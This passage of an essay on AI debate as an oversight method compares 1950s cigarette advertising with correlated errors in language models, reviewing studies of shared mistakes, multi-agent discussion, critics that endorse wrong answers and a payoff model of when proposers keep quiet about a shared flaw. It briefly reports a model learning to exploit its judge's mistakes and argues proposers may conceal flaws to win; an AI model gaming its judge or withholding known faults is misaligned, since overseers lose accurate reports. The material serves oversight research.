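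Lorillard, one of the smallest of the six main makers, introduced a filter cigarette called Kent. The company claimed that Kent removed more nicotine and tar than any other leading brand, and showed television viewers the dark residue that smoke left on the filter. Philip Morris promised to take the fear out of smoking. Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954. Calfee describes this as the steepest two-year decline before or since.

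Calfee's explanation is that a firm that frightens smokers loses only its own share of the sales the whole industry loses, but keeps every customer who switches to its brand. Suppose an advertising campaign shrinks the market by 9%. Lorillard, which had 6% of the market in 1952, would lose sales equal to about half a percent of the original market, and would come out ahead if it took more than that from its rivals. American Tobacco and Reynolds, the two largest firms, together had 59% and would lose more than 5%. They avoided the frightening advertisements, and the four smaller firms ran them. When Philip Morris toned down its campaign, its sales faltered and it went back to frightening smokers. Brown and Williamson, the most aggressive advertiser of filter cigarettes, was the only one of the six to sell more in 1954.

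It is uncertain how much of the fall in sales the advertisements caused, because news about cancer would have put some people off smoking anyway. Calfee replies that stronger medical evidence in 1957 and in the early 1960s reduced sales much less. Investors also seem to have thought the episode harmful. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*, a study of cigarette companies' share prices around important events, found that the fear advertising of 1953–54 lowered the companies' market value.

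All cigarette brands shared the flaw, but makers could claim that it was worse in some brands than in others. That was enough to make them talk about the flaw, even though doing so hurt the industry as a whole. A maker gained if smokers believed in the difference, whether or not it was real, and the advertisements promised protection that nobody had demonstrated.

The makers also revealed only part of the problem. Lorillard wanted smokers to worry enough to switch brands, but had no reason to want them to quit. A debater in the feature game likewise exposes a shared error only as far as it needs to win. Some smokers did quit, but no maker set out to make them. Several companies had paid for research on smoking and health for years and kept it secret. According to a 1953 magazine report that Calfee quotes, people in the industry feared that any company that spoke about lung cancer would only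 link the disease to its own brand.

The makers were also not the first to tell the public about the danger. Calfee expects campaigns of this kind mainly when customers have already heard the bad news from outside the industry, because teaching them something new is expensive and a firm's rivals can then exploit it. Before 1950, the advertisements dealt with coughs and sore throats, which smokers had already noticed. They turned to more serious fears only after doctors and journalists had publicised the link with cancer. The cigarette case is therefore good evidence that rivals will draw attention to a known common flaw if they can claim to have less of it, but weaker evidence that they will be the first to report one.

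### How the makers fell silent again

The frightening advertisements became much rarer in the summer and autumn of 1954. That September the FTC told cigarette makers that it intended to enforce new advertising guides, which it formally announced in 1955. The guides banned references to the throat, the lungs or other parts of the body, and allowed claims about tar and nicotine only if scientific evidence showed that the difference was real and significant. Calfee credits the guides and the makers' bad experience of the previous two years with ending the campaigns.

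*Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* disputes this, using documents and an analysis of the advertisements to argue that collusion among the makers, rather than the FTC, ended the campaigns. The makers had begun to act together by then. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the heads of all but one of the major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953 and set up a joint committee to insist that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Cigarette manufacturers had previously met only at dinners honouring industry leaders, according to a memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994). The memo describes plans for a public relations campaign, so it doesn't prove that they also agreed to drop the advertisements. Still, Calfee's own sources noted a decline in such advertisements in June 1954, before the FTC approached the makers, which fits the collusion account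 better.

On either account, it took an agreement or a regulator to keep the cigarette makers quiet. As long as each small firm could gain by claiming its cigarettes were less harmful, the makers would not have stayed quiet independently, unlike the two proposers at the hospital, who do so about the allergy warnings.

Competition over tar returned in 1957, when medical experts began to claim that less tar would reduce lung cancer. CNN Money's *Joe Camel* (1997) reports that tar and nicotine levels fell by nearly 40% between the middle of 1957 and the end of 1959, although lower measured levels need not mean an equal drop in harm. The FTC ruled in 1960 that tar claims were implied health claims and arranged an industry-wide agreement to stop them. Calfee found that tar and nicotine then fell much more slowly, until the FTC reversed its policy in the late 1960s and makers could again gain by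 advertising lower figures than their rivals.

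## Language models that make the same mistakes

Cigarette makers could each claim that their cigarettes had less tar than their rivals'. An AI proposer has fewer chances to make a similar claim about a flaw when the models behind the competing plans make the same mistakes.

### Three plans and one flaw

Suppose the hospital asks for three plans instead of two, and each has a 20% chance of losing the allergy warnings. Suppose also that criticism always exposes this flaw unless all three plans share it, so the hospital gets a flawed plan only in that case.

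If each of three proposers has a 20% chance of submitting a plan with the flaw, and they err independently, the probability that all three plans have it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Competition therefore makes the flaw 25 times rarer than it would be with a single plan.

The benefit is smaller if the proposers tend to err together. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe this, assumes that the chance of the flaw varies from task to task. Some tasks contain a trap that catches most models and others don't, and the chance averages out at *p*. The correlation *ρ* between any two plans is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always have the flaw together or lack it together. If the first *k* plans all have the flaw, the probability that the next one has it too is

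(*p*(1 − *ρ*) + *kρ*) / (1 − *ρ* + *kρ*).

When *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.6, the first plan has the flaw with probability 0.2. If it does, the second has it with probability 0.68, and if both do, the third has it with probability 0.8. The probability that all three plans have the flaw is the product of these, about 10.9%.

| Correlation between plans | All three plans have the flaw | Some have it and some don't |
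|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 48.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 33.6% |
| 0.6 | 10.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The last column shows how often the plans differ in a way that criticism can expose. At a correlation of 0.6, even perfect criticism only roughly halves the risk compared with a single plan. Adding more proposers lowers the risk slowly. With ten plans, all ten would have the flaw 5.7% of the time, compared with about one time in ten million if the flaws were independent.

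The correlation alone doesn't determine how often all three plans have the flaw. If the three proposers wrote identical plans on 60% of tasks and independent ones on the rest, the correlation would again be 0.6, but all three plans would have the flaw 12.3% of the time. Real criticism is also imperfect, so the hospital would do worse than the table suggests.

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for different models on at least one kind of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on estimating quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. The correlation between errors was 0.59 for two different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. If errors in plans were correlated like errors in these estimates, three proposers made from one model would give the hospital a flawed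 plan nearly 18% of the time, so the hospital would gain little from asking for more than one plan.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

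*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes follow-up work that traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of error, mainly in geometric calculations. The programmers had not communicated, so several of them must have gone wrong independently on the same difficult parts of the task.

Ron and his co-authors then repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and test software. They gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models in all, and asked each model for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115.

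One mistake accounted for much of this. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 158 pairs of versions from different agent systems, both versions failed on at least one input, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

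However, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, including every version from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests. The circle mistake was common, but in a contest that included one of these 27 versions, not every competitor would have shared it, and a rival could have demonstrated it with a single input. Majority voting among three versions also reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

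Criticism can do better than voting here because it needs only one of the three plans to be sound, while a majority vote needs two. In the hospital example with a correlation of 0.6, at least two of the three plans have the flaw 19% of the time, so a majority vote on whether the warnings matter would barely improve on a single plan.

A larger study of code found less benefit from voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three came from one model. Asking a model for unconventional solutions had almost no effect on whether its programs failed together. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest or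 smallest values a problem allows. This is a bad sign for plans, because a reviewer is also most likely to overlook problems that arise only in unusual conditions.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Most measurements of correlated errors come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It excludes all other questions because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. The data are the published results of two leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores.

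| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more than would be expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Errors were also strongly correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

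Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models added to its agreement, holding the others fixed. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on questions both got wrong was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm.

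*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers can still count as similar. It is calculated as (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *c* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

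Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.013, so their expected agreement, *e*, is about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is about 0.42. A score of 0 would mean the two models agree no more than independent models do.

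Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

A hospital that hires the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three proposers whose remaining mistakes overlap heavily. It should still prefer them to weaker models. If each plan had a 5% chance of the flaw and the correlation between plans were 0.8, all three would have it 3.6% of the time, compared with 10.9% in the earlier example. But most of that improvement would come from better plans, and competition between the proposers would add little.

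Better models also may not always make more similar mistakes. On the contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. Their study had only twelve models, but it tested whole programs, which resemble plans more closely than multiple-choice answers do.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than random choice predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this using 38 models and ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models towards the same wrong answer. Pairs still shared more errors than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The effect is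 smaller than the raw agreement rates suggest, but it shows that tempting answers don't fully explain the shared errors.

These studies compare pairs of models, but a flaw escapes criticism only if every plan has it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and that all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%).

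### Forecasts and a misleading correlation

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the models behave almost like a single forecaster with some noise.

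The models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models had forecast them confidently and correctly. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before.

A more serious problem is that the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions turned out "yes" and two forecasters picked probabilities between 0 and 1 at random, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

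The estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected have a similar weakness, because every model's error depends partly on the true quantity. All 15 models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, which would correlate their errors even if they shared no mistakes specific to particular questions. But when the researchers removed this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question fell only from 0.83 to 0.69, so the models also erred in the same direction on particular questions.

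### Prompts, random seeds and answer letters

Some of the apparent overlap in models' errors comes from how researchers run their tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, July 2026) examined the idea that models lacking the same piece of knowledge should all fail the questions that require it. Answers to groups of questions would then tend to be right or wrong together.

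Ali first gave the same questions to one model many times. No such groups appeared when the model produced each answer separately, but they did when all the answers in one round used the same random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. One model had copied the answer letters from the examples.

Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from general skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters. Most of it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. A weak pattern remained when Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in every arrangement. It depended mainly on Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-identical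 models.

This is a good reason to be cautious about multiple-choice results. Two models that both guess "A" when unsure will often choose the same wrong answer without sharing a mistaken belief, and this may explain some of the agreement in the leaderboard data. However, Ali tested whether groups of questions fail together, not whether two models give the same wrong answer to one question. The test could also miss patterns involving only a few questions or models. A habit of guessing the same letter cannot explain why coding agents from different companies chose the wrong circle.

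Shared flaws could be less common in plans than in answers to multiple-choice questions, because a plan can go wrong in many ways and a question offers only a few wrong answers. They could also be more common, because many flaws in plans are omissions, and two very different plans can omit the same thing, as the hospital's original two did.

Some evidence comes from tasks with more practical uses. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) had language models label documents for research. In one task, pairs of models shared about 52% of their errors on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. Even this task has a fixed set of labels, so the correlation for real plans could be well above or below the 0.6 in the worked example.

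### Where the overlap comes from

Developers pretrain their models on large parts of the same public internet, so an error or omission that is common there can end up in all of them. If most published guides to moving hospital records ignore free-text notes, models from several companies may learn to ignore them too. Spiro suggests shared training text as one reason for similar forecasts but doesn't test it separately from the other possible causes.

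When proposers are built on the same model, giving them different instructions may change how they write but leave the same gaps in their knowledge. In the code experiments, programs from one model failed together more than programs from different models, which supports this. However, Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that different models from the same family made more similar errors than unrelated models, so buying from another company may not help much.

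After pretraining, developers teach models to follow instructions, often using similar data and methods. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similar errors in models that had been through this stage. This fits the idea that similar training makes models more alike, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

Proposers with different base models can still make the same mistakes if they get the same instructions. The programmers in the 1986 experiment, for example, all read one specification. If the hospital's request describes the standard fields but never mentions the notes box, it may mislead every proposer in the same way. Ali's results show that even the examples in a prompt can do this. When the request causes the shared mistake, rewriting it may help more than adding another model.

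**Training against the same judge.** If a judge overlooks lost allergy warnings, a proposer gets no reward for keeping them. If plans that ignore the notes box also look cheaper and simpler, training rewards those plans. Two proposers trained separately against this judge could both learn to leave the warnings out, even if they came from different companies and started with different knowledge. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed part of this process in a single model, which learned to exploit its judge's mistakes when it had no critic.

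Training proposers against the same judge is particularly troublesome because it steers them towards the flaws that the judge is least likely to notice. Varying the base models doesn't remove that pressure. Training each proposer against a different judge might, if the judges miss different flaws, but AI judges can share mistakes with one another and with the models they assess. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

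Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Neither study trained proposers on these verdicts, so it remains uncertain how strongly a shared judge makes their plans alike.

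## Debates between language models that share an error

Models that make the same mistakes might still catch them by reading one another's work. Researchers have tested this in two kinds of experiment, both called debate. In a cooperative discussion, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and no model wins. This can show whether any of the models detects an error. In a contest, a judge rules on the answers after hearing the criticism, which can also show whether a model gains by pointing out an error. Most of the evidence on shared errors below comes from cooperative discussions, because the best-known contests assigned the two sides opposite answers.

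### Discussion without a winner

In 2024 Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu published *Multi-LLM Debate*, a theoretical account of debates between language models. According to *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), they showed that a debate can become an echo chamber, in which a majority of models that share a misconception suppress the correct view of a minority.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this could happen. Suppose one of three models has noticed the hospital's notes box and thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the plan will lose the allergy warnings. The other two say that the plan copies everything. If the first model treats them as independent witnesses, each four times as likely to be right as wrong, their combined evidence is 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 against its view, and it gives up a view that was correct. But if both learned the same misconception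 from the same guides, they should count as one witness, and 4 to 1 would not outweigh 9 to 1. If all three models share the misconception, they agree from the start.

The wording of a request can also bias a model towards one interpretation, so copies that all receive the same leading request are likely to begin a debate with the same bias. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) treats leading questions and mistaken majorities as versions of the same problem. It proposes mixing several interpretations inside one model, a method that matched or beat debates between copies of a model while using a fraction of the computation.

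*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well discussion works with nine models and 13 sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Seven of the sets were text only and six included images. In the simplest form of discussion, three copies of a model answered, read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. The paper compared this with a single answer and with a majority vote among five answers produced separately by one model.

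On the text questions, discussion scored between 0.2 points below the vote and 1.3 points above it, depending on the model. On questions with images, discussion beat the vote by a few points, but the vote often did worse there than one direct answer.

Li and colleagues then drew 100 failed cases at random and sorted them by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions, which the paper calls "collective delusion". In another 17, a correct answer came up during the discussion, but the final step that combined the answers missed it. In the remaining 18, a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion deteriorated, for instance through repetition.

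The 65% is a share of failures, not of all discussions. With only 100 cases, the true share could plausibly be between 55% and 74%. Li and colleagues do not report which models or methods the cases came from, and they did not compare these cases with the same agents working alone. The figure therefore can't show whether discussion created the false assumptions or only failed to remove them.

Using different models didn't solve the problem. On a selection of the text questions, mixed groups averaged 72.9% in the simplest form of discussion, the same as the best single-model group. The worst single-model group averaged 63.6%, so mixing models protected against choosing a poor model.

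In one method, one of two agents had to play devil's advocate against the other's answer. With every model tested, this method scored 2 to 13 points lower on the text questions than a single direct answer. Li and colleagues think forced objections can derail sound reasoning. The agents were following an instruction to disagree and had not been trained to win, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in a contest with rewards.

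### Talking compared with thinking alone

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debating agents with agents working alone. They wrote or collected 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and the safety of requests. Three copies of a small model answered each question separately and then discussed it for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the same three agents reconsidered their answers, also for three rounds, without seeing one another's.

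The table covers questions that had a reference answer and didn't ask for a number.

| Model | Accuracy of the majority after discussion, compared with the first vote | Unanimous wrong answers after discussion, compared with reflection | Groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity: share that adopted the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +7.4 points | 73% |
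| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

Discussion made the groups slightly more accurate than a vote did, but it also left them unanimously wrong more often than reflection did. Unanimity would reassure a supervisor more than any other outcome. Some reference answers are moral judgments or expected refusals, so a "wrong" answer is not always a factual error.

Most groups that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous settled on the majority's answer. This was also the most common source of unanimous wrong answers.

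Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to. If *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors, the number is 3 / (1 + 2*ρ), so it falls from 3 to 1 as *ρ* rises from 0 to 1. In longer runs, on questions where the agents had at first disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. Three agents that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10, which implies a correlation between about 0.2 and 0.4.

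The arguments that agents wrote for changing their answers may be poor evidence of why they changed them. Batra and colleagues made some agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the agents that would end up changing their answer, 49% to 65% already gave their eventual answer at this point, depending on the model. In reflection, the share was 13% to 35%. A supervisor who reads three well-argued revisions may therefore be seeing one answer that two of the agents adopted and then justified.

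These models are far smaller than the ones a hospital would probably use, and larger ones may be harder to sway. Still, the results suggest a risk in letting proposers confer before they submit plans. Suppose two of three competing proposers would lose the allergy warnings and the third would keep them. The third could win by pointing out the loss. But if the three discuss the task first, the third may adopt the others' approach, and then all three plans would have the same flaw and no proposer would gain by revealing it. Drexler recommends narrow communication channels between AI systems to prevent collusion, and they would also help here, even though the proposers aren't colluding.

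### Contests between a right answer and a wrong one

In the best-known debate experiments, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. According to Carro and colleagues, Michael's team found that debate helped judges more than hearing from a single adviser did, and Khan's team found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers had optimised the debaters for persuasiveness.

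*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from debaters quoting the evidence. When Zachary Kenton and others tested weak judges in 2024 on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, debate had little or no effect.

The experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams cannot show whether debaters stay silent about a shared flaw, because one of the two answers was always correct. The wrong answer therefore always had a flaw that the correct one lacked, and the other debater gained by pointing it out. Forcing the judge to choose between the answers also did no harm, since one was always right. Both debaters might still have overlooked the same important sentence in the text, but the results would reveal this only if it led the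 judge to the wrong answer.

In their study, Carro and colleagues were concerned that the debaters, whose developers had trained them to be truthful, would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to arguments that fitted its assigned side. This makes the contest clearer, but it rules out cases where two models agree on something false.

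This newer work adds a comparison of judges. The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate improved their accuracy, as reported earlier, but with a single adviser their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for model judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

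Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Weighted voting worked best for human judges, raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. When similar model judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs, so discussion can lead similar judges away from a correct answer, as it can with debaters. The opposite pattern appeared on diverse panels.

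None of the experiments described here directly tests whether proposers stay silent about a shared flaw because they gain nothing by revealing it. A direct test would give two proposers plans with the same defect, such as the lost allergy warnings, and reward whichever proposer the judge chose. The researchers would also ask each proposer in private to list the faults in both plans. If the proposers named the lost warnings in private but not in the contest, ignorance could not explain their silence. The researchers could then repeat the contest with a reward for every confirmed fault to see whether the original reward had caused the silence.

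### A critic that may agree with the proposer

Elasky and colleagues came closer by allowing both debaters to hold the same wrong view. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the proposer's answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers after hearing only from the proposer.

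| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's error rate, proposer alone | Judge's error rate, with critic | Wrong answers the critic endorsed, as a share of all answers | The same, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 27% |
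| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.4% | 13.0% | 37% |

The critic clearly helped the judge with three of the five pairs of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) of *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program tried to build a tree for any total from *n* up to a maximum, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a case with three points, where the total can't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

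Elasky and colleagues report that critics gave unwarranted endorsements to 7–20% of all proposers' answers. Most of the answers were correct, so they could not receive an unwarranted endorsement. Critics endorsed 22–53% of the wrong answers, and this range is the better measure of how often a critic will miss an error.

The critic had no plan of its own to protect. In the programming contests, the instructions said that the critic would lose if it missed an error, and that both sides could win if the answer was right. A critic that saw an error therefore had a reason to name it, and the judge was free to reject the answer in response. So in most cases where the critic didn't name an error, it most likely hadn't seen it.

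This explanation is uncertain. The programming instructions also told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution, which may have made it too lenient. The rewards existed only in the instructions, since nobody trained the models on the outcomes. The proposer and critic were always copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the missed errors a different model would have caught.

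The transcripts support the idea that critics and proposers shared a blind spot. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of them and judged that in 85–100% of the wrongful endorsements, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. No person has verified these labels. One example comes from pilot debates on mathematics that Elasky and colleagues left out of their main results. A problem asked how many sweets a class of 25 students would need. The proposer misread the conditions, added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and approved the wrong answer.

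When the critic misses an error, the judge may well miss it too. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge became about as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the Gemini models, the critic endorsed wrong answers in 8.3% of all cases, and the judge accepted wrong answers at the same rate. This suggests that the judge relied heavily on the critic, though it doesn't prove that the wrong answers were the same ones.

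In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often failed to check the critic's claims. One proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on 0, but the gpt-oss judge incorrectly replied that the program handled 0 separately, and approved it with 99% confidence. In a sample of this judge's correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

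A judge that saw only the answer and the critic's opening position did about as well as one that read the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues also tried two proposers that each defended their own answer without criticising the other's. On programming problems, using two proposers instead of one did not clearly help one judge and made another worse.

### When the answer key is wrong

Measuring shared errors requires knowing which answers are wrong, and the usual tests are sometimes mistaken. Elasky and colleagues found this when they ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. One task was to write a program that produces a series of dates. According to the description, the series should have as many dates as there are days in a given range, counting both the first and the last. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten, and both debaters wrote programs that produced ten dates.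 The automatic test required nine and failed both programs.

Their review, which relied largely on language models, found possible problems in 646 of the tasks. In earlier experiments with the uncorrected tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposer's answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tests and unclear descriptions.

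Errors in answer keys matter especially in research on shared errors. If two models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the models may have made the same mistake, or the key may be wrong. The scores are the same in either case, so someone has to check the task itself.

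## The holiday debate with a right to reject both plans

So far the traveller has had to pick Alaska or Bali, even after learning that both trips clash with the exam. Suppose the traveller can instead reject both and stay at home, which is worth 0. In the last row of the table, the traveller has not studied and would fail the exam anyway.

| What the traveller has heard | Alaska | Bali | Home | Forced choice | With a right to reject both |
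|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 7 | 6 | 0 | Alaska | Alaska |
| The exam | −1 | −2 | 0 | Alaska | Home |
| The rain | 5 | 6 | 0 | Bali | Bali |
| The exam and the rain | −3 | −2 | 0 | Bali | Home |
| An exam the traveller will fail anyway | −1 | −2 | −8 | Alaska | Alaska |

The exam doesn't affect the traveller's choice between the two trips, but it is a differentiating flaw when the traveller compares either trip with staying at home. The exception is when the status quo has the same flaw. A traveller who will fail regardless loses the same 8 points at home, so the exam is no reason to stay there. Likewise, if the hospital's doctors never see the notes box in the old database either, keeping that database does not help patients with allergies.

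Irving and colleagues let debaters choose what to argue for, so Bob could answer "stay at home" in their game. He would lose by 7 points if nobody mentioned the exam and win by 1 if he mentioned it. A separate right to reject matters when the rules demand a plan from each side or assign the sides in advance. Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, but their judges needed no third option because one of the two statements was always correct, whereas two holiday plans can both be bad.

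### What a proposer gains by speaking

The right to reject both plans lets the traveller act on news of the exam, but it doesn't give Alice or Bob a reason to share that news. Whether they have one depends on what they earn when the traveller stays at home.

Let *W* be the reward for winning, *L* the reward for losing, and *R* what each debater receives if the traveller rejects both trips. Bob's chance of winning if nobody mentions the exam is *p*. By staying silent he can expect

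*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

If he names the exam, the traveller rejects both trips with probability *q*, and Bob receives *R*. Otherwise the traveller goes ahead, and since the exam lowers both scores equally, Bob's chance of winning is still *p*. Speaking also costs him *c*, for instance because it uses up space he could have spent on something else. His gain from speaking is therefore

*q*[*R* − (*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*)] − *c*.

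The table shows this gain when *q* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.05.

| Bob's chance of winning in silence | Win 1, lose 0, rejection 0 | Win 1, lose −1, rejection 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.29 | +0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −0.37 |

In the middle column, rejection is as bad for Bob as losing. Mentioning the exam can only eliminate whatever chance he had of winning, so he stays silent however badly he is doing. Firms keep quiet about hidden fees for much the same reason when informed customers would buy nothing.

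In the right-hand column, rejection counts as a draw. Bob gains by speaking if his chance of winning is below about 0.47, because he can exchange a probable loss for a probable draw. Alice, whose chance is then above 0.53, would prefer that nobody mentioned the exam, but the traveller needs to hear about it only once. If both debaters' chances are between 0.47 and 0.53, neither gains enough to outweigh the penalty for speaking.

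Equally skilled debaters may not be evenly matched in this sense. Two copies of the same model can propose trips of very different quality, and the copy with the worse trip may soon detect that it is losing.

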